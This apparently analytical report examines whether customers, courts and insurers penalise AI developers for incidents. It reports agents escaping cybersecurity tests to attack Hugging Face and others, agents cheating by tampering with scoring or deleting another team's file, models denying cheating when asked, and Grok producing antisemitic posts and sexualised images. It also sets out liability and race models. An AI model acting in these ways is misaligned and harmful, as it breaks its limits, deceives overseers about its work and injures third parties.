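OpenAI began its review because its agents had escaped from a cybersecurity test in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed its involvement five days later. People familiar with the investigation said that OpenAI did not notice the attack until well after Hugging Face had contained it and someone had alerted the FBI, according to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*.

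In September OpenAI began publishing cases of misbehaviour by its agents under a new disclosure framework, starting with six, as Forlini (2026) reported in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*. By 16 October it had published 19. The latest four included two that OpenAI rated "critical" but had taken months to discover or disclose, according to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

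Other developers had similar incidents. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. Its report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly but had not tried to hide it. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Muncaster (2026) reported in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that agents from Anthropic and OpenAI attacked "real people and organizations" during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute.

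OpenAI has 19 published cases and Anthropic has four, but this difference does not establish that OpenAI is the reckless firm. The two companies may search their records with different thoroughness and publish different kinds of case, and nobody outside knows how many agents each one runs. Waymo and Tesla are hard to compare for the same reason. Other evidence against OpenAI does not depend on counting: it was slow to notice the attack on Hugging Face, and it said nothing to Australia for a month. Both are poor conduct, but they would make OpenAI reckless in this report's sense only if its rivals had done clearly better.

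The spread of these break-ins across developers matters more to customers than the ranking. A business that wanted to leave OpenAI because its agents had attacked outsiders would have found that agents from Anthropic, Google and Meta had done the same. By contrast, passengers avoiding ValuJet in 1996 could choose other airlines that had not had a recent crash.

Developers did set some limits on themselves. Anthropic paused its highest-risk reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, according to the commentary *anthropic has some alignment problems*. The pause was a real sacrifice because a few months' lead is valuable in this industry. It is evidence that a firm can learn from its incidents without first losing customers.

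### Grok's two scandals

On 8 July 2025, after xAI changed Grok's instructions, the chatbot posted antisemitic messages on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed posts within hours and apologised within days. Six days after the posts, the Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million. Wired reported that the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, dropped a planned deal for Grok because of the scandal. But the agency signed one in late September, less than two months after approving products from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

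The second scandal did much more harm. From late December 2025, users of X used Grok to turn photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. The victims were third parties who had not consented. Many of the paying customers had asked for the images themselves, so they had little reason to punish xAI for producing them.

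Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in the second week of January, and the Philippines followed within days. The UK's media regulator and the European Commission opened investigations. xAI restricted Grok's image tool in mid-January. All three countries had lifted their blocks by the start of February, so the bans lasted about three weeks at most. The bans seem to have forced a specific change, as permit suspensions are meant to, but they did not threaten the company's survival.

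The scandal did not stop xAI from raising money. The company announced a $20 billion funding round on 6 January, while the images were still spreading. Investors had probably agreed to most of it before the scandal, so the round is weak evidence that they didn't care. In February SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, took over xAI in a deal that reportedly valued xAI at $250 billion, more than its valuation in the January round.

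This report has counted the sale of a business as an exit, but counting xAI's sale would be misleading because Musk controlled both xAI and its buyer, and Grok stayed on the market. It would make xAI the only frontier developer to exit soon after a scandal. The price is also weak evidence of what an independent buyer would have paid. The merger gave Grok the same kind of protection that Amazon gives its drone business.

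### Lawsuits over suicides

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters. His mother sued Character.AI, which is not a frontier developer, and Google, which had licensed its technology and hired its founders. In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle that case and several others on undisclosed terms. By then Character.AI had stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots.

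The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI in August 2025, four months after his death. They argued that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts, and OpenAI denied responsibility. The company introduced parental controls in September. Seven more lawsuits followed in November, four of them over suicides. Texas has since sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe when it was not.

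Proving that a chatbot caused a suicide is much harder than proving that a car hit someone, because many other things may have contributed. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations showing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is about 1.2 million people a week out of 800 million users. Many of them would have been at risk without ChatGPT, and some may have got help because of it. But with so many of these conversations, a small flaw in how a chatbot responds to a suicidal person could affect a very large number of people.

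The lawsuits seem to have made the companies more careful, although the press and politicians were also pressing them to be. It is less clear that customers wanted more caution. When OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model in August 2025, many subscribers demanded it back because they liked its warm and flattering manner, and OpenAI restored it for them within days. Their pressure delayed the model's retirement until February 2026. GPT-4o was the model at issue in the Raine case, in which the plaintiffs argued that this manner was part of the danger.

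### The boycott of early 2026

In February 2026 the US Defense Department pressed Anthropic to let the military use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defense secretary said he would label the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Defense Department that night.

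The next day, Americans' removals of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% from the day before, compared with a typical daily change of 9%, TechCrunch reported, citing the research firm Sensor Tower. Downloads of ChatGPT fell by 13% that day, while downloads of Claude rose by 51%. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. Organisers of a campaign called QuitGPT soon claimed that 1.5 million people had taken part.

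These percentages make the loss look larger than it was. A 295% rise means about four times as many removals as the day before, but there are few removals on a normal day. OpenAI had just reported 900 million weekly users and 50 million paying subscribers. The campaign's count of 1.5 million people included some who had only signed up or shared its message. If all of them had been subscribers and had cancelled, OpenAI would have lost 3% of its subscriptions, or about 0.2% of its weekly users if they had all been ordinary users who left.

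How long the boycott lasted is less clear, because the sharpest figures cover a single weekend. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users at the end of September, so within seven months, and probably much sooner, new users had more than replaced any who left. That total covers all of OpenAI's products, so it is not strictly comparable with the February figure.

The reaction still had an effect. Altman admitted within days that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added wording against the surveillance of Americans. Staff at OpenAI and other AI companies had also protested, so customers were only partly responsible for the change.

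This is the best evidence so far that AI users will switch for the sake of other people, but their choice was unusually easy. The dispute was simple to understand, it had a named rival on the other side, and moving to a free app took a minute. The company had also announced the disputed decision itself. Customers would have none of these advantages if an accident came to light three months after it happened, at a company whose rivals had had similar ones.

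In the same episode, the government punished Anthropic, a company that markets itself as safe, for keeping two safety limits. If the customers who then moved to Claude did so because they saw it as safer, the punishment worked against that market pressure for safety. Neither effect is easy to see in Anthropic's revenue. The company put its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at about $14 billion in mid-February and more than $30 billion in early April. Most of this revenue came from businesses, and demand for Anthropic's coding tools probably explains far more of the increase than either the boycott or the ban.

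### Cheating rates and commercial success

If the market favours safer developers, their products should differ in safety and the safer ones should sell better. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security start-up Gray Swan on 1 December 2026, allows a rough comparison. One of its tests measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary to reach a goal. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to free up storage space and deleted a file another team was using.

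| Developer | Share of runs with cheating | Commercial position |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026 |
| Anthropic | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5), 14.1% (Opus 5) | Fast-growing revenue, mostly from businesses |
| Google | 8.0% to 19.5% (Gemini 4 models), 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | More than a billion monthly users of its Gemini app |
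| xAI | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) | Part of SpaceX since February 2026 |

The two companies whose agents cheat least are also the two most successful AI start-ups, which seems to support the optimists. But Google makes the model with the worst score, and Alphabet said in October that the Gemini app had gained about 350 million monthly users in a year. Google can promote Gemini through its search engine and Android phones regardless of whether its agents cheat.

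The correlation between low cheating and high sales probably has other causes too. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra as the two most capable models in November, and Kahn's reporting on Anthropic suggested that businesses put capability first when they buy. High sales may also lead to less cheating, since a company with more revenue can pay more people to train it out of its models. Most of the growth came before Gray Swan published these scores in December, so customers could not have been relying on them during that time.

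The scores are imprecise. The plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, as Faisal noted, so Gray Swan's figures can't separate it from the Gemini 4 model that scored best, though they clearly separate the best models from the worst. But on another of Gray Swan's tests, which measures whether outsiders can trick an agent with hidden instructions, Google's newest models were among the strongest. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. A model may behave better when it recognises that someone is testing it.

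Rankings also change quickly. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs on its cybersecurity tests and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that all five models cheated and most would not admit it when asked. These tests differ too much from Gray Swan's to compare the percentages directly, but the order of the two companies reversed. On Gray Swan's figures, a customer who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in July because of cheating would have had a reason to move back by December.

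More encouragingly, companies' newer models did better than their older ones. Anthropic's score improved from 14.1% with Opus 5 to 4.1% with Opus 5.5, and every Gemini 4 model did far better than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Developers seem to be fixing the problem in new models faster than customers could punish them for the old ones. They have a commercial reason to do so, since an agent that fakes its results is useless to the customer. They have much less commercial reason to fix an agent that does its job well but harms someone other than the customer.

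### What growth can hide

In an October 2026 essay, *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd put OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue at $100 billion by July. It was about $30 billion at the end of 2025, according to the companies' own figures. This growth alone is not enough to conclude that nobody has punished them.

Both figures are too early to include much of a reaction to the latest incidents, so they can't support that conclusion about them. Todd's figure is from July, the month in which Hugging Face disclosed the attack on it and two months before the public learned of the Medicare breach. OpenAI announced its 1.2 billion users on 29 September, days after the breach made the news. The figures are better evidence about the Raine lawsuit and the February boycott, which came earlier.

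Even then, rising demand can conceal a real loss. OpenAI's reported users rose by a third between February and September. That could have happened in at least two ways:

no loss, and 33% growth: 1.33 × 1.00 = 1.33

5% of users lost to the boycott, and 40% growth: 1.40 × 0.95 = 1.33

In the second case, OpenAI would have lost about 60 million users to the boycott by September, and the published total would be the same. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher would need to know how fast OpenAI would have grown without the boycott. Economists who study airlines deal with this problem by comparing the airline that crashed with its competitors. That comparison is less reliable for AI companies because their competitors also had incidents in the same months. Event studies of share prices don't help much either, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares that summer, and Alphabet's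 and Meta's share prices depend mostly on advertising.

These companies have grown, so no penalty so far has come close to driving them out of the market. A loss hidden from outsiders may still make managers more careful if they can see it in their own figures.

But the faster a developer is growing, the more users an incident would have to drive away to remove it from the market. OpenAI's users increased by up to a half in the year to September 2026. With growth of a half, an incident would have to drive away a third of its users to cancel the year's gain, since 1.5 × ⅔ = 1. Binance lost an eighth of its market share in the week after hackers stole $6.3 billion from it in October 2026, and US airlines lost 10 to 15% of one month's traffic after a fatal crash. An AI developer growing this fast could suffer a loss of either size and still end the year with more users than it had at the start.

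## Whether an AI developer would bear the cost of a catastrophe

AI incidents so far have been small enough that developers could pay for them and keep growing. Many experts think much larger accidents are possible, such as an AI-assisted attack on a power grid or the release of an engineered disease. Cruise lost its permits, its chief executive and eventually its funding over an accident that it reportedly settled for $8 million to $12 million, so the penalty far exceeded the harm to the victim. In an AI catastrophe, the harm would probably exceed the penalty, because it could be greater than the value of everything the responsible company owns.

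### How much of the loss a developer would face

The AI policy writer Dean Ball gave a simple example, which Baker (2026) quotes in *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design*. Suppose Anthropic, then worth about $800 billion, releases a model that someone uses for a cyberattack causing $5 trillion of damage. Anthropic could hand over everything it has and most of the damage would remain unpaid. If the chance of such an attack is 1%, the sums are:

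expected harm: 1% × $5 trillion = $50 billion

most the company can expect to lose: 1% × $800 billion = $8 billion

company's share: $8 billion ÷ $50 billion = 16%

The AI developer would bear 16% of the expected harm from the attack, and other people would bear the remaining 84%. A company that cared only about money would reject a $20 billion precaution that removed the risk entirely, because the precaution would prevent $50 billion of expected harm but only $8 billion of that would fall on the company. The 16% share doesn't depend on how likely the attack is, because the probability multiplies both the company's loss and the total harm, so it cancels out.

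Baker thinks a company would go bankrupt well before it had paid out its full market value, since much of that value is goodwill. If it could pay at most $400 billion, the share it would bear falls to 8%. The company might still spend more than 8% of what it should on safety, because the first precautions usually do the most good. In Baker's example, with a one-in-10,000 chance of the same attack, the company would choose to spend $13.3 million on safety, or 38% of the $35.2 million that would be best for society. But the expected harm would be more than ten times what it would be with the larger budget.

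Five trillion dollars is an extreme figure. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimated that a grid attack would have to black out about 100 million people for roughly a week to do $100 billion of damage. A company worth $800 billion could in principle pay for that damage. Developers have also been rising in value. Schneier and Sanders (2026) report in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that both companies filed to list their shares in June 2026 amid talk of trillion-dollar valuations.

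A high valuation doesn't guarantee that a start-up could pay a large claim, though. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out that AI start-ups own mostly intangible assets, such as algorithms and a brand, and employ people who can leave for a competitor. These assets and employees could lose much of their value to the company just when it needed to pay victims, as FTX's own token did when customers wanted their money. Trout judged that a sudden $20 billion liability would plausibly bankrupt many of the start-ups but not Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon. His figures date from 2025, when Anthropic was worth about $60 billion, so the largest start-ups could now survive a bigger claim.

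Trout was surprised to conclude that limited assets are not the main problem. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash to cover a major accident. He thinks they respond more to the race for customers and for a technology that its developers expect to transform the world.

### Proving who caused it

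The 16% figure holds only if a court always identifies the developer and makes it pay. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains why courts might not. If a criminal uses a model to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. Even if she does, several companies may have adapted the model, hosted it or built the product around it. A judge may also decide that the developer could not have foreseen the misuse. If the victims in Ball's example had an even chance of winning, the developer's expected loss would fall to $4 billion, or 8% of the harm.

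In very large cases, judges also sometimes limit damages that seem "enormous" or "indeterminate". Indirect losses could be the largest part of the harm. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, cite estimates that the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost about $150 billion in today's money, of which lost lives and property made up only $56 billion. They attribute most of the rest to fear, which changed how people spent. Insurers also withdrew cover for terrorism, which grounded flights and stopped building projects. A developer whose model set off a similar panic would be unlikely to pay for all the indirect losses, such as those from cancelled flights.

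Most victims would be third parties, who do not buy from the developer and so could not punish it by taking their business elsewhere. In a large enough disaster, many customers would be victims too and would react, but they would still have to decide which company to blame.

### When the whole industry takes the blame

An accident at one firm can hurt careful firms in the same industry. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The public and regulators turned against nuclear power generally, which damaged the American industry's profits and slowed its growth. When the plant's owner sued the reactor's manufacturer, embarrassing evidence about both began to emerge. Other plant owners pressed them to settle, and they did, according to Trout. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut nearly all its reactors for several years.

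An AI catastrophe could have the same effect, because governments might restrict every developer and customers might avoid them all. Or a government might rescue the responsible developer because the economy or the armed forces depended on it. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of AI deployments, so closing one of these companies could be very disruptive.

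In the worst case, an accident would kill most people or leave an AI system in control of them, and there would be no market in which customers could choose a safer company. The people running AI companies would presumably die or lose power too. Fear of this might keep them careful, and economists have modelled whether it would.

### Models of competition and safety

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) begins with ordinary accidents. One company makes a language model, and several competing firms pay to use it, such as travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Each agency suffers the fines or reputational damage from its own chatbot's mistakes. The model's maker bears none of these losses directly, but it can charge more for a safer model.

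Competition makes the agencies spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit. Safer chatbots lower an agency's costs and let it take sales from its rivals, but the industry as a whole gains nothing when a customer switches agencies. The maker may spend too little, because safety training benefits all its customers and the maker gets only part of that benefit when it bargains over fees. Fiercer competition can also reduce total safety spending by leaving the agencies with less profit to protect.

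This result is fairly encouraging for everyday mistakes and fits the earlier evidence that developers fix faults their customers notice. But Tsoy excludes catastrophes. Tsoy also assumes that AI does not let one firm drive out the others, so the model cannot show whether unsafe firms leave.

In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), Vanderbilt University economist Polborn models a contest in which each competitor decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful and improve the competitor's chance of winning, but beyond some unknown point they cause a disaster that hits everyone equally.

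The risk depends only on the least restricted technology, so a competitor that is more cautious than the most reckless one gives up some of its chance of winning without making anybody safer. Every competitor therefore loosens its restrictions to match, and the one that most wants to win sets the level of risk for all of them. If real developers behave like this, the market has no safer firm to select, because they have all loosened their restrictions to the same level.

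Polborn works through an example in which the risk rises steadily as restrictions loosen. With N competitors, the chance of catastrophe in the safest stable outcome is:

1 ÷ [1 + N² ÷ (N − 1) × (1 + π ÷ N) ÷ (απ)]

Here π is how much the keenest competitor values winning relative to how much it fears the catastrophe, and α is how much stronger technology improves a firm's chance of winning. If one of two firms has technology 10% stronger than the other's, it wins 57% of the time when α is 3 and 95% of the time when α is 30. The following results assume that the keenest competitor values winning only a tenth as much as it fears the catastrophe (π = 0.1).

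| Competitors | Risk if strength matters moderately (α = 3) | Risk if strength is nearly decisive (α = 30) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 42% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 39% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21% |

Each of these competitors suffers the disaster in full, so none is judgment-proof in the usual sense. They take the risk anyway because none could protect itself by being careful while the others were not.

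Two competitors are more dangerous than ten, because with many competitors a slightly stronger technology improves each firm's chance of winning by less, so firms have less to gain from loosening restrictions. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reached the opposite result with different assumptions. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks). Each additional firm makes the others devote a larger share to speed. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even when they expect success to do them more harm than good, because a competitor's catastrophe would hurt them anyway.

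AI developers hurry to release products first, as in the 2026 model, and also compete over how much freedom to give their agents, which is closer to Polborn's model. The models differ on whether losing a competitor would make the remaining firms safer, so it matters which firm leaves. Suppose Polborn's contest has three firms, one of which values winning twice as much as the other two. With α at 3, the risk falls from 6.1% to 3.5% if that firm leaves, but rises to 6.7% if one of the others does. An accident that removed the most eager firm could therefore make the industry much safer, provided the accident was not itself a catastrophe.

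### Release dates and exit dates

Even an accurate penalty may arrive too late. Cruise left the market 14 months after its crash, and Uber's self-driving unit left 33 months after its crash. Lawsuits can take even longer. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that several years or even decades can pass between a claim and a final judgment.

By contrast, Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis. At that pace, a developer would release about 35 models in the time it took Cruise to lose its funding. Even in the 22 days it took California to suspend Cruise, the developer would release one or two.

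Counting releases exaggerates the difference, since many new models are only slightly better than the last and no company is likely to keep up that pace for long. Changes in ability are more informative. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that the length of task an AI agent can complete alone doubles about every four months. Over 14 months, that is 3.5 doublings, or about an 11-fold increase. A reckless developer could therefore release systems far more capable than the one that caused the accident before a penalty forced it out.

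Speed also helps safety, because a developer can withdraw a faulty model from its own servers within hours, whereas a carmaker may need months to repair its cars. But the developer has to notice the fault first, and OpenAI took up to 55 days to discover that its agent had broken into the Australian Medicare portal.

### Bringing the penalty forward

Governments could try to make developers pay before a catastrophe happens. Liability law is the obvious starting point because it already covers AI companies and does not require a regulator to predict every danger. Courts usually require proof that a company was negligent. Legislators could instead impose strict liability, which would make developers pay for certain harms however careful they had been. Under negligence law, a company may avoid investigating a risk because its findings could help someone sue it, and strict liability would reduce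 this perverse effect. The main objection is that developers might abandon useful products. Strict liability also does nothing about harm that exceeds a company's assets.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, has a proposal for that. He wants courts to award extra damages when a smaller accident could easily have become a catastrophe, so that the company pays while it still can. In Ball's example the developer escapes $42 billion of the $50 billion expected harm. If near misses were ten times as likely as the attack itself, a 10% chance, a court would have to award this much after one of them to close the gap:

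$42 billion ÷ 10% = $420 billion

That award would be more than half the company's value, for damage that did not occur. The court would also have to estimate how close the company had come to disaster, and experts would surely disagree about that. Smaller awards would still improve the company's incentives, but they would not close the whole gap.

Compulsory insurance would bring the cost forward more predictably, since a company pays premiums before anything goes wrong. Its insurer can charge more for dangerous practices, demand inspections and fund safety research. But Trout estimates that even the best-insured companies have no more than about $20 billion of cover, which is 0.4% of $5 trillion. If there were a 1% chance each year of a claim for the full $20 billion, a fair annual premium would be about $200 million before the insurer's costs. That is less than 0.7% of Anthropic's annualised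 revenue, which is above $30 billion.

The insurer's power to refuse cover matters more. If the law barred uninsured developers from operating, a refusal would work like a permit suspension before an accident. But an insurer would need to know what to refuse. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists the ability to assess a loss's probability and size as one test of whether it can be insured, and both are hard to assess for AI catastrophes. Insurers may also be too trusting. Trout and colleagues report that nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey, only one business in five said it had mature controls over autonomous agents.

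Insurance can also encourage carelessness, because the customer no longer bears the whole loss. Trout thinks that requiring a few large developers to insure catastrophic risks through a mutual, an insurer they owned together, would do more good than harm. He works for a company that sells AI insurance, although it did not fund his paper. His model is the nuclear industry, which created a mutual insurer and an inspection body after Three Mile Island. The inspectors grade plants and rely mostly on peer pressure, but they once forced out a plant owner's chief executive by passing damaging information to the federal regulator.

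In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes that when an AI developer cannot pay all the damages it owes, its competitors should pay the rest. Riskier companies would pay larger shares, based on measures such as their computing power and AI revenue. Every developer would then have a financial reason to watch the others. One objection is that a developer might take more risks if its competitors had to cover its damages. Friedman replies that they would pay only after the responsible company had used up its own money, and that they would pressure it to reduce its risks beforehand.

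But competitors might not be able to monitor one another's laboratories, and foreign developers could stay outside the scheme. If the scheme failed to prevent a catastrophe, careful companies would have to help pay for it, which could ruin them too. The nuclear precedent is also discouraging, because American plant operators had to share the cost of one another's largest accidents from 1975 but did not police each other effectively until after Three Mile Island. Trout attributes this partly to when the payments were due, which was only after an accident, whereas a mutual collects premiums in advance.

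Under current American law, insurers cover the first $500 million or so of a nuclear accident and the industry shares roughly the next $13 billion. The government is responsible for the rest. Trout and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI, in which the government would demand security and openness in return. This would give victims a better chance of compensation, but in a $5 trillion disaster taxpayers would still bear nearly all the cost.

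### Small accidents as warnings

Developers might also learn from small accidents before a large one happens. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls waiting for severe failures "both inefficient and unsafe". It recommends that organisations make near misses easy to report and use them to update their tests and rules. According to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026), international aviation rules already require investigators to examine near misses without assigning blame, and banking rules treat them as evidence about risk. Definitions of an AI incident still differ on whether a near miss counts.

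The accident at Three Mile Island is the best reason to hope that an AI accident would lead developers to reform. It caused no known deaths, but the American nuclear industry reformed itself in response. An AI accident of similar severity might have the same effect, particularly if it frightened the public.

Small accidents may not be enough, because organisations often fail to apply the lessons of earlier disasters. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) calls these recurring errors "unlearned lessons" and finds them relevant to AI companies. For example, a Waymo robotaxi dragged a barrier months after a Cruise robotaxi had dragged a woman.

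The small accidents may also have different causes from the large ones. Fixing a chatbot that invents refund policies may do nothing to prevent a more capable model from helping someone attack a power grid. GovAI calculated that a $100 billion grid attack would be about 10,000 times as disruptive as any recorded cyberattack on a grid. Engineers can learn from the recorded attacks, but they have no experience with one near that scale.

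### Developers who ask for regulation

Some developers want the government to act before an accident happens. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for legislation requiring frontier developers to assess their risks and accept outside testing. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. Amodei opposes a general pause. The FRONTIER Act, a bill already before the US Congress, would require incident reports and create an emergency shutdown power, according to *AI #179 Part 2* by the blogger thezvi.

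Axios reported in December that David Sacks, who now advises President Trump, had called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping the rules for its own benefit. The suspicion is reasonable, because tests and paperwork cost a rich developer relatively little, and a waiting period could protect a leader from a competitor that was catching up. In Tsoy's model, very strict rules can also drive a provider out of the market.

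But self-interest does not make the proposal insincere or wrong. The University of Chicago's account of the 2026 race model, *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, points out that firms may support common rules because they reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. A developer that slows down alone risks losing its customers, a risk it avoids if its competitors slow down too. Sacks himself predicted in 2024 that the companies most concerned about safety would lose the race. If he was right, careful developers have good reason to ask for rules that bind everyone.
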